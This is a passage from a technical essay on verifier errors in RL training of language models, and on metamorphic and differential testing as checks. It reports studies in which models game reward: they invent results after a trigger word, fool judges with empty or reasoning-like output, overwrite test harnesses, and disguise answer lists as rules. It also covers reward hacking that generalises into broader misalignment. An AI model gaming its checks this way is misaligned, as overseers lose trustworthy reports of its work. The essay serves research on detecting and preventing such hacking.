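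The $J$ formula does not capture this. Three of the seven wrong rollouts pass, so the false-accept rate is 43%. The false-reject rate is zero, which gives a respectable $J$ of 0.57. If the errors were random, each wrong program would pass only 43% of the time, earn less reward on average than the correct one, and gradually disappear. Here one wrong program passes every time. As it replaces the other wrong programs, the false-accept rate climbs towards 100% and $J$ falls towards zero.

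Rad and colleagues show that when a prompt has several correct solutions, GRPO tends to converge on whichever was most common at the start. A wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct solution, so their result suggests that GRPO would tend to converge on the wrong program if it started out more common than any correct one.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors by introducing them into an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new questions per step. They then used a correct verifier to measure accuracy on 500 fresh questions.

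| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% away from the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
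| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They sort the outcomes into three kinds. One is a delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends up close to what clean training reaches. Most of the random errors had this effect, and so did rejecting the formula marker, because the models soon stopped using it.

In a plateau, accuracy improves but stops rising at too low a level. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to give answers that were only close to correct. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer. Because nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, training did little to make the answers more exact.

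The word "python" caused a collapse, a fall in accuracy during training. The models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, rather than adding the word to a normal solution. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one output gave −33.054. The verifier accepted it, so training reinforced inventing results. "Certainly" did less damage because the models put it in front of their usual working, which was often right.

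The pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3, with delays, plateaus and a collapse under the same kinds of error.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

An error rate measured before training describes the outputs the model produces at that point, but training changes those outputs. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated the problem by halving the range of near misses a verifier accepted, so that it allowed errors in only one direction, either slightly too high or slightly too low. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the models trained with it were worse. A range on both sides of the correct answer still rewards aiming for that answer, whereas a one-sided range seems to teach the model to overestimate or underestimate.

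In another experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-reject rate began near 100%, but both models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English and added repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

These cases also show why false rejects can become less common during training while false accepts become more common. The policy can learn to give a correct answer in a form the verifier accepts, but a false accept rewards the policy for the error, so it makes that error more often.

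To predict which false accepts will do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. If $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would get from a perfect verifier, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

The conditional advantage is positive when outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the model's other attempts at the same questions, and negative when they are correct less often. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The results depended on both the conditional advantage and how often the model used the phrase before training.

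| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the model learned to do the sums properly before it found the trigger. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, was common enough for training to reinforce, so the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The two phrases with positive values led to plateaus because outputs containing them were usually sensible calculations.

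The same verifier can therefore seriously harm one model without affecting another. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word "python" during training, so the error didn't affect what it learned. The error's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false accept only half the time, neither model kept exploiting it.

With a correct verifier on every tenth step, training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

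### Leaky tests in a real benchmark

Egashira and colleagues chose their own errors, and a real test suite might not contain any that are so easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors that MBPP's tests already had. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended set, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 problems, rewarding one group with the original tests and the other with the extended ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

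Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other group. On 292 problems that neither group had trained on, scored with extended tests, they finished 0.20 points behind. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind, well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang set in advance. The original tests inflated the training scores without measurably reducing the models' ability to program.

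That limit is large compared with the gain from training, though, which was only 1.6 to 2.9 points of accuracy, depending on the benchmark. The experiment cannot rule out a loss of 0.74 points, which would be roughly a third of the total gain.

A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones may still be correct, because the extended tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs that had earned reward and found that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Some of the others failed because an extended test rejected correct code or used an input that the problem did not allow. The share was 69% under an earlier version of the classification rules, and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests.

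The policy did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests more often. False accepts made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that training rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach them to look for weak tests.

### How the two results fit together

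A planted trigger such as "Certainly" earned the reward whatever sum the model was attempting, so every step reinforced the same habit. A gap in MBPP's tests, by contrast, affects only one problem. If the tests for a sorting problem never include an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can pass, but this doesn't help the model on a problem about dates. Held-out problems have different gaps, so a model that has learned to fit one gap has no advantage on them.

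The wrong programs were also more varied than the three identical copies in the worked example. Zhang found 55 genuinely wrong programs for the gap that produced the most, and all 55 were different. Different programs reinforce each other only in what they have in common. On most problems, correct programs also passed and received the same advantage. All the passes were false accepts in only about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

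If this explanation is right, errors that nobody planted should also be dangerous when a single trigger works on many questions. Gupta and Joshi report two cases. Some language models used as judges accept an answer because it begins like reasoning, and when a policy was trained against one such judge, 94% of its outputs were eventually just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

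Plesner and colleagues may have seen something similar when they replaced MBPP's tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. They did only one training run with each judge and did not identify what the policy had exploited.

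Zhang's result does not settle what happens with larger models or longer training. A more capable model might find a strategy that works across problems, such as guessing which inputs the tests are likely to contain and handling only those. The 32-billion-parameter experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows that scale does not protect a model from planted triggers, but it does not establish whether a large model would discover natural gaps. Zhang doubled the run length to 800 steps for two other small models and found no growth in exploitation. For one of them, the test was inconclusive because it would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. Both runs used the same 250 short problems as before.

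### Which error costs more

Testers have good reason to worry about false alarms, because each one sends a developer looking for a bug that does not exist, and developers start ignoring a tool that raises too many. A missed bug can do much more damage once the program is in use, but the test that missed it has not made the program any worse, and another test may still catch it.

Training tends to reverse this order when the policy can exploit the error. In the arithmetic experiments, accepting any answer that contained the word "python" lowered Qwen's score by 85 points, while rejecting the formula marker lowered it by less than one. A false reject usually deprives the policy of some useful feedback, but a false accept rewards a wrong answer, and does so more and more often if the policy can exploit it.

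For errors that the policy cannot exploit, the evidence is mixed:

- Random false accepts did more harm than random false rejects in the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues. In the arithmetic task, the same was true for Qwen, but OLMo lost 13.5 points to random false rejects at a 50% rate and only 6.1 to random false accepts.
- Ordinary false rejects in mathematics also have a price. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. Repairing such verdicts raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. That gain is larger than the 0.20 points Zhang obtained by repairing false accepts, though the tasks and models were different.
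- When false rejects depended on the format of the answer, Cai and colleagues, also cited in the survey, reached a score of 31.2 with a correction for them and 20.4 without.
- A verifier that rejects every answer in some subject gives the policy nothing to learn from there, and no change of format will help.

If a team replaces a strict rule with a more lenient model as judge, the judge will accept correct answers that the rule rejected, and it may be more accurate on a fixed set of outputs. Huang and colleagues found that such judges could still produce worse policies, because the policies learned during training to produce outputs that fooled them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the change replaces a mild error, rejecting correct answers, with a dangerous one, accepting wrong answers, only if the policy can trigger the judge's false accepts. A team cannot tell whether it can from the judge's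 average accuracy.

### When reward hacking spreads

A policy that exploits its verifier may also change in ways unrelated to the task. Zhang cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly misaligned, behaving badly in situations unlike those where it learned to cheat.

This may depend on what kind of hacking the model learns. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in MBPP read like honest attempts and lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider effect, although the experiment did not test for it. Overwriting the test harness, the program that runs the tests, is more clearly cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could do this, and two of eight learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone. In another part of the study, six models first learned from examples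 of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 training steps.

A software test that misses a bug leaves the program unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a pass changes the model's weights, which also produce its behaviour on other tasks, so a reward for cheating on a coding task can affect what the model does in a conversation. Correcting the verifier afterwards may not undo the change. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues that Zhang cites, the rate of hacking fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the capability it had acquired.

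## Metamorphic relations

One check on the prime counter, that the count does not go down when the limit goes up, can be run without knowing the correct count. This is a metamorphic relation, meaning one that must hold between a correct program's outputs on related inputs. Such relations appeal to people who train AI systems on tasks that have no answer key. But the program that prints 7 for every limit also passes this check, so a relation that is useful for testing may still be a poor reward.

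Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation for a function $f$ as a condition

$$R\big(x_1,\dots,x_n,\;f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big),\qquad n\ge 2,$$

that must hold if $f$ is what it is supposed to be. To test a program $P$, the tester puts $P$ in place of $f$ and checks the condition. It has to involve at least two different inputs. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is a useful check but not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns one input at a time. The condition need not be an equation either. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results.

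### From one test to the next

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in 1998. Testers at the time studied the tests that exposed a fault and usually set aside the ones that passed. In *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), they proposed using each passed test to build new ones. The standard illustration, which Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) give in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, is a program that computes sines:

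1. The tester finds a relation that every correct program must satisfy, here sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*).
2. The tester picks a source input by any method, say *x* = 12, and runs the program. It prints −0.5365, and few people could say whether that is right.
3. The relation supplies a follow-up input, π − 12, which is about −8.858.
4. The tester runs the program on the follow-up input.
5. The tester compares the two outputs, allowing for rounding. If they differ, at least one is wrong and the program has a fault. If they match, the test passes.

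A computer can repeat steps 2 to 5 with random inputs for as long as anyone likes.

In the 1998 report, the follow-up inputs come from a guess about what the programmer might have got wrong. One program looks up numbers in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester still assumes there is a fault and searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place. The program finds neither, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half.

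Another program solves systems of linear equations. It solves one system correctly, which substituting the solution back into the equations confirms. Swapping two of the equations should not change the solution, but the program reports that the reordered system has none. A policy asked only to solve the original system would deserve the reward for its answer, but one correct solution would not be enough if the policy had been asked to write a solver. Checking the metamorphic relation would then expose the fault.

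### How many faults a few relations catch

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how close a set of relations comes to a full oracle. They took five Java programs, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into knapsacks, and made between 212 and 1,905 copies of each, planting one small fault in every copy. Students with no experience of the method had three hours of training and then up to ninety minutes per program to write relations. Working separately, they produced 99 valid ones.

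The researchers compared the relations with two benchmarks that used random inputs. One noticed only crashes, and the other compared every output with that of the correct program. If the three methods catch $n_{\text{crash}}$, $n_{\text{oracle}}$ and $n_{\text{rel}}$ faulty copies, the relations close this share of the gap between crash-only testing and an oracle:

$$\frac{n_{\text{rel}}-n_{\text{crash}}}{n_{\text{oracle}}-n_{\text{crash}}}.$$

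Of the 99 relations, 55 closed at least half the gap on their own and 19 closed at least nine tenths, but 14 closed less than one tenth. Together, all the relations for a program closed between 96% and 118% of the gap. The figure can exceed 100% because the follow-up inputs sometimes exposed faults that the random inputs missed. On average, three to six relations were enough to close 90% of the gap, depending on the program. Varied relations generally did better than the same number chosen at random. The students' relations also exposed three real faults in the original code of two programs.

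These were small programs with clear specifications, but the method has also worked on large ones. In their review, Chen and colleagues describe a test for compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run. The tester runs a program on some input, deletes the statements that did not run, and compiles both versions. The two compiled programs must behave the same on that input. This relation exposed over 100 faults in two widely used C compilers, GCC and LLVM. An earlier attempt with metamorphic testing had found one fault in GCC and one in another compiler, so the choice of relation matters a good deal.

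Liu and colleagues explain why so few relations can be enough. Suppose the correct program and the faulty one compute different polynomials, each of degree at most $d$. The two polynomials agree on at most $d$ inputs, so almost any input exposes the fault. They argue that checking a relation is like checking one such input, and that a program that passes several different checks is therefore probably correct. The argument relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that a faulty program is not very different from a correct one.

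Planted faults satisfy that assumption by design, since each faulty copy differs from the correct program in one small place. A policy's output may not be close to anything correct. The 90% figure therefore applies to programs that somebody tried to write correctly, and it is a poor guide to how many wrong outputs would go undetected once training has selected for outputs that satisfy the relations.

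### Satisfying a relation without doing the task

A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the sine relation, because both runs give 0. So does any program that computes $g(x)+g(\pi-x)$ for some function $g$, because replacing $x$ with $\pi-x$ only swaps the two terms.

More relations shrink this set but may not remove the worst members. Sine also satisfies sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), sin(*x* + 2π) = sin(*x*), and the addition formula

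$$\sin(a+b)=\sin(a)\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}-b\right)+\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}-a\right)\sin(b).$$

The zero function also satisfies all of these relations, but one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, rules it out. A program that computes sin(5*x*) by mistake satisfies the relations and gives the correct values at both π/2 and π/6. It fails at π/4, where it returns −0.71 instead of 0.71.

An incorrect program can satisfy a metamorphic relation. For example, shuffling a list should not change the sorted result, but a program that always returns an empty list passes that test. Metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not necessarily sufficient, and Chen and colleagues point out that even a complete set of them might not amount to an oracle.

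Testers rarely meet programs that ignore their input, but an optimiser may well find one, since ignoring the input is an easy way to satisfy any relation that requires the output to stay the same. Suppose that each arithmetic question comes in two wordings and a model gets a reward of 1 whenever its two answers match. A model that is right 90% of the time on each wording, independently, and never gives the same wrong answer to both gets 0.81 on average. A model that answers 7 to everything gets 1. The reward ranks the useless model above the good one, so it is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

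How much this matters depends on whether the relation tests a verifier, tests a trained model, or supplies the training signal.

### Relations as tests of a verifier

A verifier is an ordinary program that does not change during testing, so metamorphic testing should work on it much as it does on other programs. If $g$ is a correct answer and $T$ rewrites it without changing its meaning, such as by writing ½ as a decimal, then a verifier $V$ with $g$ as its reference must accept $T(g)$, and any rejection is a false reject. If the rewriting changes the meaning, any acceptance is a false accept. Nobody has to judge the individual cases, because the correct verdict follows from how each case was built.

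In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four widely used mathematics verifiers this way. The AI company Hugging Face had reported that one evaluation tool accepted only about 94% of its own correct answers, apparently because it had trouble parsing LaTeX, the standard notation for typing mathematics. To find out which kinds of answer were failing, Xin applied 43 transformations, in 14 groups, to 4,990 correct answers, about 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

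Some transformations keep the meaning of an answer, and some, such as adding 1, change it. Others are ambiguous. For example, a verifier that rejects "The answer is 5" is not faulty if its developers never claimed that it could extract an answer from a sentence. Xin therefore counted failures only on the forms that each verifier's developers claim it can handle.

| Verifier | Accepted equivalent answers | Returned a verdict | Largest source of failures |
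|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two modes of the Math-Verify software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. The percentages in the table cover somewhat different inputs, because the verifiers are meant to handle different forms. When Xin left out the synthetic answers, the range was still wide, from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two verifiers changed places.

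Most of Math-Verify's problems were trivial. Both modes accept ½ in LaTeX but reject it when a full stop or line break follows. The SymPy cascade, which tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra, accepted every equivalent answer it could judge. Its only failures were crashes and parsing errors, which a training pipeline would probably still score as zero.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers in a predictable pattern, because its numerical comparison allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. When Xin added 1 to correct answers, the cascade rejected every altered answer whose original was below 10,000 and accepted all the others. The other three verifiers rejected every altered answer. The threshold can't be seen from the cascade's average false-accept rate, which was 16.0% over the 1,287 altered answers.

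Xin ran no training, but the results in the previous section suggest that rejecting a full stop should do little lasting harm, because a policy can learn to leave it out. The tolerance may be more of a problem. There are hundreds of millions of primes below eight billion, so the cascade would accept a count that was off by tens of thousands. The logarithmic integral, a formula for estimating the number of primes, comes within a few thousand at this size. A policy could earn the reward with this estimate and never learn to count primes. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar plateau with a much wider tolerance of 10%.

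Counting failures is therefore a poor way to decide which one to fix first. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two verifier patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, over ten random seeds. Reward hacking also rose with an error's universality, meaning how widely it was rewarded across prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect. This fits the previous section's explanation of why planted triggers did more damage than the gaps in MBPP's tests.

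### Relations as tests of a trained model

The same method works on a policy or on a reward model, which scores responses during training. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In one of its examples, a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and changing "good" to "excellent" should not change the label. For a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) suggests increasing the gravity and checking that the policy uses more thrust.

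Relations about language are less certain than relations about numbers. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2 using 36 relations. On average, 18% of the tests failed, and for one relation the rate reached 80%. The researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. In the rest, a paraphrase might have shifted the meaning, or two different outputs might both have been acceptable. A tester can inspect and discard these false alarms, which is tolerable if there are not too many.

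Reward models are fragile under such tests. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs of responses, one better than the other. Most of the transformations changed both responses in the same way, so a sound reward model should still prefer the better one. It tested ten leading reward models and found large drops in accuracy, often to below chance. In the original mathematics pairs, the better response always put its final answer in a box, and the worse one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A model whose accuracy drops this way gives some of its reward for the box, so a policy trained against it could learn to put wrong answers in boxes.

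*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a metamorphic relation to find a shortcut that the original verifier had rewarded. Each task describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks that the rule gives the right direction for every train in the task. A model can pass by just listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west"). Some models disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or car 10_1".

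The researchers renamed every train and car, left colours and other attributes alone, and checked the same output again. The renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed with the original names but failed with the new ones. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Shortcuts | Hardest tasks solved properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% |
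| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% |

Models that Helff and colleagues believe had no RLVR training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts, so the researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The counts support a weaker claim, because GPT-5 Nano alone accounts for about three quarters of the shortcuts, and two of the OLMo models had RLVR training and took none. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained the GPT models. The best comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, because the second had a longer run of the same training. Only the second took shortcuts, and it took just 13.

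The renaming test worked well for finding shortcuts. It needs only the model's output, and it avoids the ambiguity that caused many false alarms in the language tests, because renaming cannot change what a logical rule means.

### Consistency as the training signal

Using a relation as the only training signal brings back the zero function. The clearest case is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a language model represents as true without giving it any correct answers. For each yes-or-no question, they build two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with "no". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations on each statement and returns a probability $p$ that it is true. The two statements contradict each other,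 so their probabilities should add up to 1. Training minimises

$$\big(p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the metamorphic relation. A probe that always returns 0.5 satisfies it perfectly, so the second term penalises a probe that doesn't clearly favour either answer. On average across the models and datasets tested, the resulting probes were somewhat more accurate than the models' direct answers.

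Ruling out 0.5 is not enough to single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, prove that the loss is just as low for any yes-or-no property of the question. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 otherwise, and consider a probe with

$$p(x^+)=h(q),\qquad p(x^-)=1-h(q).$$

The property could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also zero. This property therefore gets a total loss of zero, the same as truth.

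The proof allows any probe, but the method uses a linear one, which cannot pick out every property from the activations. This restriction does not ensure that the probe finds truth. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probe often learned to detect the word. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it often learned to predict the opinion. The method seems to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which will sometimes be the truth.

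Later work on unsupervised elicitation, which aims to draw out what a model knows without human labels, has met the same problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would score well, so the method also penalises logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. On several tasks, models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels. But when the task was to guess an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing made that preference stand out to the model. Majority voting also uses agreement in place of correctness, since it rewards an answer for matching most of the model's other answers to the same question.

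Consistency training avoids the collapse by holding one side of the comparison fixed. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first record a model's response to a plain prompt. They then add text meant to flatter or manipulate the model and train it to respond as it did before. Because the recorded response is the target, answering 7 to everything would not satisfy the training objective. If the recorded response is wrong, however, the model learns to repeat the error on more prompts.

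Wu and colleagues anchor their reward models to scores that people gave. If $y$ is a response to prompt $x$, $s$ its score and $\tilde y$ a paraphrase of the response, training minimises

$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

A reward model that gave every response the same score would reduce the second term to zero, but the first term would penalise it. On ordinary chat, the added term raised accuracy on transformed inputs from 78.3% to 82.6% but lowered it on the original inputs from 93.6% to 90.5%. The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses or to pick training examples. Another model judged the results and preferred those from the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

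On safety questions, the new reward model was more consistent than the standard model but less accurate. Its accuracy fell by 5.8 points when the inputs changed, compared with 9.2 for the standard model, but it started lower and still ended lower, at 73.1% against 75.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few safety examples, which would have left the model poorly anchored on these questions.

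### Adding a relation to an anchored reward

The safest way to use a relation in training is probably as a veto. An output earns its reward only if it passes a check tied to correct answers and also satisfies the relation:

$$r = r_{\text{anchor}}\times \mathbf 1[R\text{ holds}].$$

If every correct output satisfies the relation, the veto never rejects a correct output and can only remove wrong outputs that would otherwise be accepted. A constant answer gets no reward for being consistent, because the anchored check gives it zero. A bonus for consistency would be riskier, because a policy that failed every task could still receive it.

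In a training experiment of this kind, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, with one run per copy. They rewarded one copy for rules that gave the right directions under the original names, and the other for rules that still gave the right directions under new names. The first copy's scores under the two checks stayed close until about step 250. Then its score under the original names kept rising while its score under new names levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero.

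The veto worked well here partly because the relation is exact. For the language relations Terragni describes, about 38% of the violations the researchers examined were not real faults, so a veto based on them would withhold reward from much acceptable work. The veto also benefited from the verifier choosing the new names after the model had submitted its rule, so the model could not write a list that covered them. A verifier for code can similarly run a finished program on fresh random inputs.

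Removing false accepts does not guarantee a better policy, even when the veto makes no mistakes, as Egashira and colleagues found with their one-sided tolerance. A team would have to train with the veto and evaluate the resulting policy with a more reliable check.

Another objection is that a model may learn to satisfy the relation without answering correctly. In the earlier example, a model answers two wordings of each question. Before training, it rarely gives the same wrong answer to both, so matching answers are good evidence that both are right. Training that penalises mismatches can make the model more accurate, but can also teach the model to give the same wrong answer to both wordings. Matching answers are then much weaker evidence, and a tester can no longer use the relation to find errors. Software under test does not adapt in this way, so testers can use the same relation for years.

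The evidence on this objection is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained their reward model only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to typing errors, format changes and other transformations, so it had learned more than the one relation. Helff and colleagues measured the second copy's gap with the same renaming check that had supplied its reward. The near-zero gap shows that the model stopped relying on names, but it could have found another shortcut. For example, a rule that lists each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would survive any renaming, because renaming doesn't change the colours or other attributes. Applying the model's rules to trains outside the task would catch this shortcut, as long as someone has the correct directions for those trains.

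## Differential testing and shared mistakes

Differential testing compares different programs' outputs on the same input, whereas a metamorphic relation compares one program's outputs on different inputs. For example, a tester can compare the counts from two separately written programs that count primes. If the counts differ, at least one program is wrong. If they match, the count looks trustworthy, even though nobody has worked out the right answer.

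In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker introduced the term pseudo-oracle for a second program, written independently to the same specification, whose outputs can stand in for the expected ones. But the second program can be wrong too. Suppose both programs are supposed to count the primes below 8 billion. If both programmers store that limit as an unsigned 32-bit number, it will wrap around to about 3.7 billion, and both programs will return the same wrong count.

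A tester learns mainly from disagreements, because each one exposes a fault. Someone rewarding a model without an answer key has to rely on agreement instead, treating an output as correct because several sources produced it. This is less safe the more often the sources make the same mistake.

### Comparing compilers

Differential testing feeds large numbers of machine-generated inputs to two or more implementations and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It uses computer time to save people the effort of working out expected results. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer company Digital. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`.

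McKeeman also warned that two different outputs can both be correct. For example, the C standard lets a compiler choose the evaluation order of a function's arguments. If evaluating one argument changes the value of another, two correct compilers can produce programs that print different results.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, dealt with this problem by controlling the inputs. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct behaviour. The 1999 C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning and 52 in which the compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith's programs either avoid these situations or give the same result whichever choice the compiler makes. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. If the same program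 prints different checksums when built with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers has a bug.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison so that 1 was evaluated as greater than 255.

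With three or more compilers, the team could take a vote to find out which was wrong. The vote always gave a clear answer, and they never saw a majority, or even two unrelated compilers, produce the same wrong output. The team would not have noticed a mistake that every compiler made, but this record makes such a mistake seem unlikely.

Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers fail differently because most of their bugs are in the optimisation stages, which work on an internal form of the program that differs between compilers. The checksum probably helped too, because two unrelated bugs affecting the same program would rarely produce the same wrong checksum. Csmith also avoids the parts of C that leave room for interpretation, where separate teams might be more likely to make the same mistake.

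### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming uses the same kind of vote in a finished system. Several teams write the program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one in a million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two such programs for signalling, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

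Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software this way, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that an output was correct whenever the versions agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind both uses.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each received 15 inputs with their correct outputs, and the finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because using the same tests for every program might have removed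 the same faults from all of them.

They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed. The average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst on 9,656.

If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the 27 versions fail on the same input is

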